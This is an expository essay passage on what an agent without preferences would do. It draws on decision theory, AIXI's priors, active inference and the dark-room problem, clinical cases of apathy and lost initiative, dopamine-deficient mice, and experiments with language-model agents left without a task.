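An engineer who can open up the agent can better tell why it acts as it does. Three machines might always go left for different reasons. The first has a table that scores every action zero, and it breaks the tie by taking the first action listed. The second has a table that scores left highest. The third has fixed wiring that never consults its table. If the engineer moves "right" to the top of the list of actions, only the first machine changes direction. If the engineer gives "right" the highest score in the table, only the first two change. These tests distinguish a tie-breaking rule from a preference, and both from a fixed response. But they require knowing which part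 of the machine is the table, and the parts of brains and large neural networks aren't labeled.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further, arguing that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the agent. On this view, people agree about one another's preferences because they evolved similar ways of interpreting each other. A commenter replies that the preference for a happy life over one of agony is a fact, and compares preferences to temperature, where the choice of scale is arbitrary but some things really are hotter than others. The three machines support the commenter's view, at least for simple devices, because they differ in ways that don't depend on the observer.

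### Systems without goals for the world

Some AI researchers hope to build capable systems that lack a particular kind of goal. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* calls a system "goal agnostic" if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to contain a dangerous agent that resists correction. According to the FAQ, such a system is best described as an agent that values only producing the right output for each input, so its utility function is not flat.

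The simplest example is InertBot, which does nothing and has no preferences about the world. The FAQ calls it goal agnostic in an uninteresting way. It then describes a second machine, DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes, and joins the two with a switch. The combined system meets the first condition because it has no unconditional preference about the world; what it pursues depends on the switch. It fails the second condition because half of the switch's positions produce a DevilBot.

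The FAQ's more useful example is a language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt works like a switch with an astronomical number of positions, very few of which produce a DevilBot. Given an empty prompt, the model still outputs text, so lacking a goal doesn't make it stop. How models behave without a task is an empirical question. The model can also play chess to win if the prompt calls for a strong player, without having a general goal of winning.

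InertBot is a difficult case for the definition. Under the FAQ's definition, a system is at least weakly goal agnostic if one can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. But one can describe InertBot as wanting to leave the world undisturbed, which it achieves perfectly by doing nothing. One could reply that this isn't the best description, but given Mindermann and Armstrong's result, simplicity alone won't show which description is best. InertBot's builder could find out by reading the code, as the engineer could with the three machines.

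The FAQ's argument about predictive models is based on how they are trained. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. A general preference for winning at chess would worsen its predictions of antichess, so training would weaken that preference or make it depend on which game was being played. Hardly any preference could improve predictions across millions of different kinds of text.

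This argument depends on a training method that scores each prediction separately. The FAQ contrasts this with rewarding the total number of correct predictions over a long episode. A model rewarded for the total could benefit from making a poor prediction now if it made later text easier to predict, and it might come to prefer easily predictable text. According to the FAQ, the further training that turned predictive models into assistants such as ChatGPT probably also gave them some values that no longer depend on the prompt.

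## Agents whose expectations do the work of preferences

An agent's goal and its prior expectations about the evidence are separate parts of its design, but they can be hard to tell apart. An unusual prior can determine what an agent does without any change to its goal, and one influential theory of the brain treats goals as a kind of prior.

### AIXI and the choice of language

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest expected total reward, with distant rewards counting for less. It gives every environment that a computer program could simulate a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. AIXI therefore has a strong inductive bias towards simple environments.

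The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such bound holds for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter begin with an "indifference prior". Suppose AIXI has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and only its first m rewards count. Leike and Hutter construct a programming language in which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. A 1 makes the environment swap the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. All strings of swap bits have the same weight, so for every environment in which action 1 earns a reward, there is an equally probable one in which action 0 earns it. AIXI's observations at one step give it no information about the swap at the next,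 so the two actions have equal expected value at all m steps and its behaviour depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule.

The twins work like the pairs of generalisations that kept Mitchell's unbiased learner from labelling a new instance. AIXI still aims to maximise reward, but its prior gives it no information about how to get any. Leike and Hutter call the language unnatural, since even its shortest program is more than m bits long. The language is also tailored to one lifetime, and the proof fails if AIXI counts rewards after step m.

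### A prior that threatens disaster

The "dogmatic prior" has the opposite effect, making one action better than all the others. For any policy that a computer could carry out, however pointless, Leike and Hutter add an environment to AIXI's prior. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect, but after a single deviation it gives zero reward forever.

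They give this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to permanent disaster. Even if disobedience would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is at most

ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099.

AIXI therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. AIXI learns to predict the results only of actions it takes, and the disaster environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions until it departs from the policy, so experience never corrects the belief.

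In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right. Such a prior can also make AIXI do nothing. An agent can therefore stay still because of its beliefs, even though its goal is still to maximize reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action.

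The threat works because the disaster is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if it looks far enough ahead and considers only environments in which it can always recover from a mistake. If those conditions don't hold, a designer can make the agent explore. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible average reward whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes the dogmatic prior as a notable problem for AIXI. It recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were true.

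In both examples the rule for maximising reward is unchanged, and the prior determines whether AIXI has a best action and which one it is. But the prior can make this difference only because AIXI prefers reward to no reward. If its utility function were flat, permanent disaster would be no worse than any other outcome, and all actions would be tied even under a dogmatic prior.

To an observer, an agent that fears leaving a policy looks just like one that enjoys following it. The observer could tell them apart by forcing the agent to disobey once. If the dogmatic agent then received any reward, it would know it was not in the disaster environment and would lose its main reason to obey, whereas an agent that liked the policy for its own sake would go back to it.

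### Preferences written as probabilities

In AIXI, the prior and the reward are different mathematical objects. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, uses probabilities for both. It grew out of the idea that living things avoid surprise. The surprise of a sensation is −ln p, where p is its probability under the creature's model of the world. A creature can reduce surprise by revising its model or by acting so that its sensations match its predictions.

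To choose between policies, an active inference agent calculates the expected free energy, G, of each one and favours those with low values. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the most intuitive version as risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = Σₒ q(o|π) ln [q(o|π) / p(o|C)] + H(o|s, π).

Here π is a policy, o is an observation and s is the hidden state of the world that causes the observation. The agent predicts observations with probabilities q(o|π). Its preferences are another set of probabilities, p(o|C), which are higher for observations it likes. The sum is the risk, which measures how far the predictions are from the preferences. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(o|s, π) is the ambiguity, or how uncertain the observation would be on average even if the agent knew the hidden state.

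Suppose the agent has no favourites among n possible observations, so each has a preference probability of 1/n. The risk splits into two parts:

risk = −H(o|π) − Σₒ q(o|π) ln p(o|C).

Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, and the predicted probabilities add up to one, the second part equals ln n for every policy. Adding the ambiguity gives

G(π) = ln n − [H(o|π) − H(o|s, π)] = ln n − I(s; o|π).

The last term is the mutual information between states and observations, which is how much the agent expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. The agent therefore favours the most informative policy. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves the same result for flat preferences, and adds that an agent with other preferences balances gaining information against getting what it prefers.

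For example, suppose a coin lies on a table in the next room, and the agent thinks heads and tails equally likely. It can look at the coin, stay in the dark, or watch a broken screen that displays "heads" or "tails" at random. The three possible observations are heads, tails and darkness, so ln n is about 1.10. Looking at the coin provides ln 2, or 0.69, of information, which lowers G to 0.41. Staying in the dark provides none, and neither does watching the screen, which is as unpredictable as the coin but unrelated to it, so G is 1.10 for both.

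If the agent chose by softmax at a temperature of 1, it would look at the coin half the time and choose each of the other two policies a quarter of the time. Once it had seen the coin, looking again would provide no information and all three policies would tie at 1.10, leaving the choice to its tie-breaking rule.

### What "no preferences" means

An active inference agent with flat preferences favors no observation over another, but it still has a reason to seek information, because expected free energy includes a term for information gain. It therefore isn't motivation-free. A flat utility function would give it no such reason to seek information.

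The agent's curiosity also depends on how the designer represents a lack of preferences. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) sets out four formulations, one of which compares predicted and preferred hidden states instead of observations. Under that formulation, an agent with flat preferences favors policies that lead to uncertain states, as long as the observations are unambiguous. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent without preferences about something as liking whatever it predicts will happen, so the risk is zero and only the ambiguity remains.

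The table gives G for the coin example under each version, with lower values being better. (There are six hidden states for the middle column, because the coin has two sides and the agent can be in three places.)

| Policy | Flat preferences over observations | Flat preferences over hidden states | Liking whatever it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the coin | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Stay in the dark | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
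| Watch the broken screen | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0.69 |

Only the agent in the first column has a reason to look at the coin. The other two avoid the screen but are indifferent between looking and staying in the dark. So even within active inference, removing an agent's preferences doesn't always make it seek information.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

One objection to the idea that creatures act to avoid surprise is that such a creature would find a dark, quiet room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, in the form of a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

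Friston answers that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as its sensations. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any moment. Every moment in the dark then has a surprise of about 4.6, even though the darkness never changes. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99%, the figure is about 0.01. Friston points out that some animals are adapted to caves, and that creatures that expect a varied world will leave a dark room as soon as they can.

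Thornton replies that the model now explains everything the agent does. He imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise. All four see a pink blob in the corner of the picture, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities. The first assumes that colours come from light falling on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects textured surfaces and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, realises that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees.

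As with AIXI's bad priors, the same objective can lead to very different behaviour depending on the agent's assumptions. Friston and his colleagues disagree about how much this matters. Friston argues that evolution selects the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark objects that many species live in the same wood in different ways, so it is unclear which of them would be best under the free-energy principle.

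A later reply relies on the information term. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that a creature minimising surprise over a long period has to learn about the world, and so will leave the dark room even if this brings more surprise at first. They say its curiosity follows from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added by hand. The table gives some reason for doubt, since curiosity appears under one way of writing flat preferences and disappears under two others. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) also notes that ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise, whereas expected free energy is not. Minimising expected free energy is therefore a different aim from avoiding surprise, and needs its own justification.

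### Whether desires are beliefs under another name

Friston's first answer is incomplete, because an animal surprised by the dark could also get used to it. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, make this point about thirst. Suppose wanting a drink is really predicting that you are drinking. If you aren't, you can correct the mismatch by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that someone lying in a dark room could predict perfectly well that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

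Thirsty people don't drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting, so an unrevisable prediction that you drink when thirsty would sometimes be wrong. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of whatever people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing. Reid had made much the same complaint about motives that always turn out to be the strongest.

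Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, accept that there is no essential difference between desires and beliefs. They say that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as expecting enough glucose even in a famine, and hold some of them with high "precision", or confidence. The more precise a prediction is, the more it leads to action instead of being revised in light of evidence. On this view, direction of fit is a matter of degree and can change. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may at first try to live up to that idea, then revise it after disappointing results. Hunger strikers refuse food because their political expectations have temporarily become more precise than their bodily ones.

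Sun and Firestone reply in a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that we have to know what people want before we can say which predictions are optimistic. A day of solitary meditation is an optimistic forecast for an ascetic but not for someone hoping for a party. They also describe a person who expects to drink too much on a night out, so brings less cash. If confident predictions fulfil themselves, this prediction ought to encourage the drinking. Defenders could say that the prediction lacks the right kind of precision, but they would need to explain why some confident forecasts drive action and others lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. The obvious explanation is that people want some of the predicted outcomes and not others.

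Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that attempts to solve the dark-room problem with predictions alone either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that the theory's explanatory tools include no desires, drives or reward signals. Clark disagrees, arguing in *Beyond desire?* that desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs.

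### Two theories with the same name

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the two sides have often been discussing different theories. In the optimistic version, predictions fill every role, including that of desires, and the objections about thirst and revision apply. In the version with expected free energy, the agent stores its beliefs about the world in two tables, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C. They say that table C contains desires, even though its contents are called "prior beliefs".

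They illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue and correctly concludes that its world is blue, but it still prefers red. If this preference were an ordinary belief about what the agent would see, the evidence should have weakened it.

Researchers have also tried having agents learn table C from experience. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021), which Junker and colleagues describe, agents came to prefer whatever they observed most often, so those that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor who orders at random in an Italian village restaurant, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night. People can often tell after one bite that they dislike a dish, however often they are served it. The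 simulations show that expectations can become preferences, but these preferences form regardless of whether the outcome is good.

Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can be simple or complete, but not both. With predictions alone it has trouble explaining motivation, and with a separate table C it resembles ordinary theories of belief and desire. The argument about the blue world is convincing for agents built with these tables, but it doesn't show that brains have a separate table C.

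They are less convincing about Buridan's ass. They argue that the optimistic version can't explain how an agent chooses between two equally precise predictions, and that appealing to random noise only denies that the options were equal. Noise in the predictions might make one option more precise, but noise in the muscles could send the ass left without changing how it ranks the piles of hay.

Kiefer's more recent *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) still distinguishes desires from beliefs. It defines desires by their role in generating action from within, and says that prediction error drives them instead of weakening them. When someone finds their cup empty, their belief that it contains coffee should weaken, but their desire for coffee leads them to go to the kitchen. Kiefer works within active inference, so one can accept much of its mathematics without treating desires as ordinary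 beliefs.

### If the merger succeeded

Suppose the optimistic version were right and a single set of predictions served as both an agent's beliefs and its desires. An agent that gave each of n possible sensations a probability of 1/n, whatever it had sensed before, would be an unbiased learner in the sense that it favoured no prediction. Every sensation would also have the same surprise, ln n, so the agent could not expect any action to reduce its surprise and would rank all actions equally. Its lack of inductive bias and its lack of motivation would then be the same property, a uniform distribution over sensations, rather than two analogous ones.

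Even then, the agent wouldn't have to stop, since a tie-breaking rule could still determine what it did. This agent also differs from the one in the dark room, Thornton's surprise-avoiding creature, which treats the frequencies of its past sensations as probabilities. That is already an inductive bias, and the creature stays in the dark because it expects the darkness to continue.

If the two biases were identical, nobody could remove one and leave the other, but the version with separate tables allows this. If a designer flattens table C, the agent in the blue world still understands its surroundings and, on the usual formula, explores whatever it remains uncertain about. If the designer flattens the agent's beliefs about where each movement leads, it still prefers red but doesn't know which way to go, like Hume's creature without custom. The agent loses something different in each case,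 although the biases look alike because both are written as probabilities.

Some supporters of Friston's principle claim more broadly that anything that persists can be described as if it were minimising free energy. Junker and colleagues point out that this claim covers rocks and oil drops as well as people, and places no limit on the mechanisms inside them. Beliefs and desires could be identical in such a description but still separate in the agent itself, so the identity couldn't show that an agent stripped of one would lose the other.

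## People and animals that lose motivation

Damage to a small region deep in the brain can leave someone awake and able to move and reason, but almost completely inactive. People in this state come closer than anyone else to being motivation-free agents, so their behaviour gives some idea of what such an agent might do.

### Idle until someone asks

In 1981, the French neurologist Laplane and his colleagues described a 25-year-old businessman who had suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) recounts that he lay awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and showing no interest in anybody, but could play high-level bridge when someone prompted him. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes the syndrome as a loss of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse.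 Patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. The damage is to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex that help to start movements, and it usually affects both sides of the brain.

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, uses an older name for much the same syndrome and describes several more patients. One was a 19-year-old woman in Corsica with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest before going home, and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she lay down under an umbrella on the beach, stayed there after the shade had moved, and was badly sunburnt.

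A 60-year-old professor used to be so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. After small strokes in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain, he sat in silence opposite his neurologist until he was asked a question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said that he had been thinking about nothing. He remained like this throughout seven years of follow-up, although his memory was intact and he was still highly intelligent.

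These cases are good evidence that the ability to reason doesn't by itself start action, much as Hume argued. But the professor's reasoning was not entirely normal. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, where people have to discover a sorting rule from feedback, he had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. Discovering a rule requires trying some out, so this failure may have been another effect of his inertia.

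None of these patients had lost every preference. A 64-year-old retired police officer came closest. He still ate, but he never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without a meal, and he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his old favourites. The professor, who had no appetite either, said that he ate "by principle" and did things "just because I ought to". That might have been a surviving preference for doing his duty, or habit. Schmidt and colleagues add that patients with the syndrome may react appropriately to good or bad news before returning to their neutral state.

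Someone who plays bridge well also has to favour winning tricks over losing them, at least during the game. A request to play can give someone that goal, but only if they tend to do what others ask. Habib points out that prompting sometimes fails. The case reports don't show whether the tendency to comply is a preference or only a disposition.

Some people who lose their drive still have compulsions. One of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients with damage on both sides of the brain, some of whom had elaborate repetitive routines as well as inertia. Many people with damaged basal ganglia keep their initiative. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* found reports of abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28% of people with caudate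 lesions and 10% of those with lesions in the neighbouring lentiform nuclei.

### Squeezing on instruction and for money

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether these patients had lost the link between an expected reward and action. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it. Parkinson's is a demanding comparison because it depletes dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and often causes apathy too.

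Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, to see how people reacted to the sums on offer.

The two groups responded similarly to instructions, so the patients with auto-activation deficit could understand a request and adjust their grip. Their skin conductance also responded to the money much as the Parkinson's patients' did. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not vary their force with the amount at stake. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the brain damage disconnects movement from the evaluation of rewards. The evidence that these patients still evaluated the money is weaker than the evidence about force, because skin conductance measures arousal,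 which can reflect stress or surprise as well as an interest in money.

The loss of motivation can be reversible. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a sociable man of 41 who became withdrawn after strokes on both sides of the brain. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. Although he loved music, he never set up his sound system after moving flat, because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ and movements were normal, and he did not seem depressed.

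In one test, KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or right. Only one side paid money, and the paying side changed from time to time. Healthy volunteers took an average of 206 milliseconds to look at a target on the paying side and 219 on the other. KD took 235 and 236. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, he took 211 and 238. The difference disappeared when he stopped treatment and returned when he took ropinirole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors directly. On ropinirole he also talked more spontaneously and found a job, and his score on part of an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is in the normal range.

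KD is a single case, and both he and his doctors knew when he was taking the drugs. But practice can't easily explain an effect that came and went with treatment. Before treatment, the money made no difference to his speed, but an instruction was enough to get him to move his eyes promptly to both targets.

### Indifference to reward and dislike of effort

A person may do nothing because no reward seems worth having or because every action seems too much trouble. Pessiglione (2021), in *Computational fingerprinting*, separates these explanations with a model of the grip task. Let F be the force of a squeeze as a fraction of the person's maximum, and let R be the money on offer for a maximal squeeze. Leaving out fatigue, the value of the squeeze is

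V(F) = (1 + kᵣR)F − k_c F/(1 − F).

Here kᵣ is the person's sensitivity to money and k_c their sensitivity to effort. The 1 represents other benefits of squeezing, such as pleasing the experimenter. The cost of effort rises without limit as the force approaches its maximum. If squeezing is worthwhile at all, the best force is

F = 1 − √[k_c/(1 + kᵣR)].

The table shows what happens as a person stops caring about more and more of these things. For illustration, k_c is 0.25 and kᵣ is 0.3 per euro until the person stops caring about the corresponding thing.

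| What the person cares about | Best force for €1 | Best force for €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Money, other benefits and effort | 56% | 75% |
| Other benefits and effort | 50% | 50% |
| Effort only | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | all tied | all tied |

The patients who squeezed equally hard for every sum resemble the second row. Someone in the third row never squeezes, but only because they prefer rest to effort. A motivation-free agent belongs in the fourth row, where doing nothing is no better than squeezing hard and a tie-breaking rule has to settle the force. So when a patient sits still all day, it doesn't follow that an agent without preferences would do the same. The patient may have lost interest in every reward and kept a dislike of effort. (If that explains the woman on the beach, even severe sunburn did not outweigh the trouble of moving.)

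*Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* treats the choice between these explanations as an important open question, and the answer seems to depend on the illness. Pessiglione reports that Parkinson's disease reduces sensitivity to reward, while the most consistent change in depression is greater sensitivity to effort. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* (2026) links apathy to overweighting effort when choosing between everyday activities. Recent work no longer looks for a single deficit. Totuk and Şahin's *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviews apathy by subtype, and *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* (2025) describes it as a multidimensional disorder of brain networks. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* identifies auto-activation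 deficit as the most severe form.

### Knowing what one wants and not starting

If a person squeezes equally hard for €1 and €10, Pessiglione's model assigns them a low sensitivity to money, but this result has two possible explanations that the model can't separate. The person may have lost a ranking of outcomes and value the two sums equally, or they may still value €10 more but have a failure somewhere between that ranking and their muscles.

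Some patients clearly still have the ranking. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* reports that people with adynamia, a loss of drive after brain injury, often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't get started. A similar problem can arise without brain damage. *The blind men and the elephant* describes a study in which autistic people had trouble only at the beginning of a word-production task. Giving them a starting point removed the difficulty.

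Apathy in Parkinson's disease seems to affect an earlier stage, the decision to act. In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, patients could accept or refuse offers of a reward for squeezing. After accepting an offer, apathetic patients squeezed as hard as the other patients.

The two failures can be hard to tell apart. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes people with frontotemporal dementia who waited in a room stocked with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They explored the room less than expected. They may no longer have valued these things, or they may still have valued them but been unable to act on that.

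Neurologists also disagree about the mechanism in auto-activation deficit. Laplane thought that the damaged basal ganglia no longer activated the frontal cortex, and brain scans of seven of his patients showed reduced activity there. Habib thinks the damage cuts a connection through which emotion leads to action. He cites a travelling salesman who became inert after two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay station connected to the same circuit. The man's memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year but his inertia persisted, which suggests that it had a separate cause. Laplane could still be right, since scans still showed reduced blood flow in part of the man's frontal cortex.

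On Habib's account, a patient could have feelings about outcomes without those feelings reaching the systems that start movement or thought. Such a patient would be evidence that a ranking of outcomes needs some further mechanism to produce action, but would not show what happens to someone who has no ranking.

### Mice that starve without dopamine

Zhou and Palmiter (1995) bred mice that could not make dopamine, by deleting the gene for an enzyme needed to produce it. The mice seem normal at birth but gradually move and eat less, and they die at about three weeks old. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that levodopa keeps them alive and feeding normally, even if it restores dopamine in the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) to only 10% of the usual level. Gene therapy that brings back the enzyme also restores their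 feeding.

These mice still have preferences, though researchers often describe them as failing to start eating, which makes them sound as if they starve for lack of a motive. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* reports that they strongly prefer sugar to water. It attributes this to dopamine being necessary for "wanting" a reward, meaning being drawn to pursue it, but not for "liking" it. Unlike Buridan's ass, these mice can starve even when they prefer one of their options.

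A later experiment casts doubt on whether dopamine-deficient mice lose even the motive to eat. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017) recorded adult mice 72 hours after their last dose of levodopa. They went to their food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they consumed much less. They had difficulty with hard pellets, so the experimenters had to give them soft gel. Dopamine-deficient mice may therefore have starved partly because they ate inefficiently.

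Losing dopamine can also disrupt movement directly. In *Dopamine-Independent Locomotor Actions of Amphetamines in a Novel Acute Mouse Model*, Sotnikova, Beaulieu and colleagues (2005) used a drug to stop dopamine production in a different strain of mice. The animals became rigid, trembled and could barely move until they received levodopa. An animal that stops eating after losing dopamine may therefore have lost a motive, some control of its body, or both.

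### Elliot's restaurants

Damage to the front of the brain can have almost the opposite effect, leaving someone active but unable to make good decisions. The best-known case is a patient identified as EVR in research papers and called Elliot by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He was a successful accountant, happily married with two children, until surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged the lower and inner parts of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still had above-average intelligence and memory and did well on many neuropsychological tests. But as *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts, he went through two divorces in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt after entering a risky venture with a disreputable partner.

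He could also struggle to make small decisions. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, he might spend hours choosing a restaurant, discussing each one's seating plan and the details of its menu.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that emotions, through signals from the body, normally mark options as good or bad before we finish reasoning about them. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* summarises its prediction that decisions made without these markers will be more random and less advantageous.

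Other explanations put less weight on bodily signals. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes Elliot's problem as a failure to base decisions on value. *Emotion-based learning* emphasises that patients like him fail to use the emotional consequences of past mistakes. Researchers developed the Iowa Gambling Task to measure such problems. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer large wins but lose money in the long run. A patient who keeps choosing those two decks might lack a warning feeling or might be slow to revise a good first impression, so a poor score doesn't show which explanation is right.

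Researchers also disagree about whether the damaged region calculates the value of rewards or regulates their influence. If it calculates value, damage should make rewards matter less, which could explain the hours spent on restaurants. If it regulates their influence, damage could make some rewards matter too much, which fits the business venture better.

Elliot still had motivations under each of these explanations. He wanted dinner, and studying menus made sense only if he cared about some features of a restaurant. He kept comparing restaurants long after most people would have picked one, and indifference wouldn't explain that delay, since healthy people respond faster when nothing depends on their choice.

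## Language model agents given no task

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back to it. People usually give such an agent a task. An agent that can act but has no assigned task is task-free. It isn't necessarily motivation-free, because it may still rank some outcomes above others, as a person on holiday does.

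Two experiments left capable agents without a task long enough to observe their behavior. In both, the agents found things to do.

### Ten cycles alone

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a private note, and the program immediately called it again with its whole history. The models could save memories and send messages to a human operator, who sent only brief replies.

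Szeider sorts the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent built projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent trails, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps by hand and found four bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Google's Gemini predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes first and recorded that the prediction had failed.

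In the other seven runs, the agent reflected on its own nature. One agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It ended by suggesting that a finite conversation might mean more than an endless one.

The pattern depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
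|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If these 18 results had been assigned to the models at random, any given model would have had about a 9% probability of getting the same pattern three times. Three of the six did. But the sample is small, and Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, at which a model nearly always produces its most likely next word, so repeated runs tend to be alike. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced all three patterns.

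### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents simulated bodies and put each on its own copy of a digital island for 30 hours. Every agent ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a coding assistant. The island had raised platforms, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no scoring system. The agents read text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the program cleared each agent's conversation and restored the island, so only the agent's own files carried over.

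The agents stacked cubes, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial.

Some agents also rested. Agent 9 made a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then replied with only a full stop to each of the next few prompts to continue. Because the program kept calling the model, a full stop was about as close as the agent could come to doing nothing.

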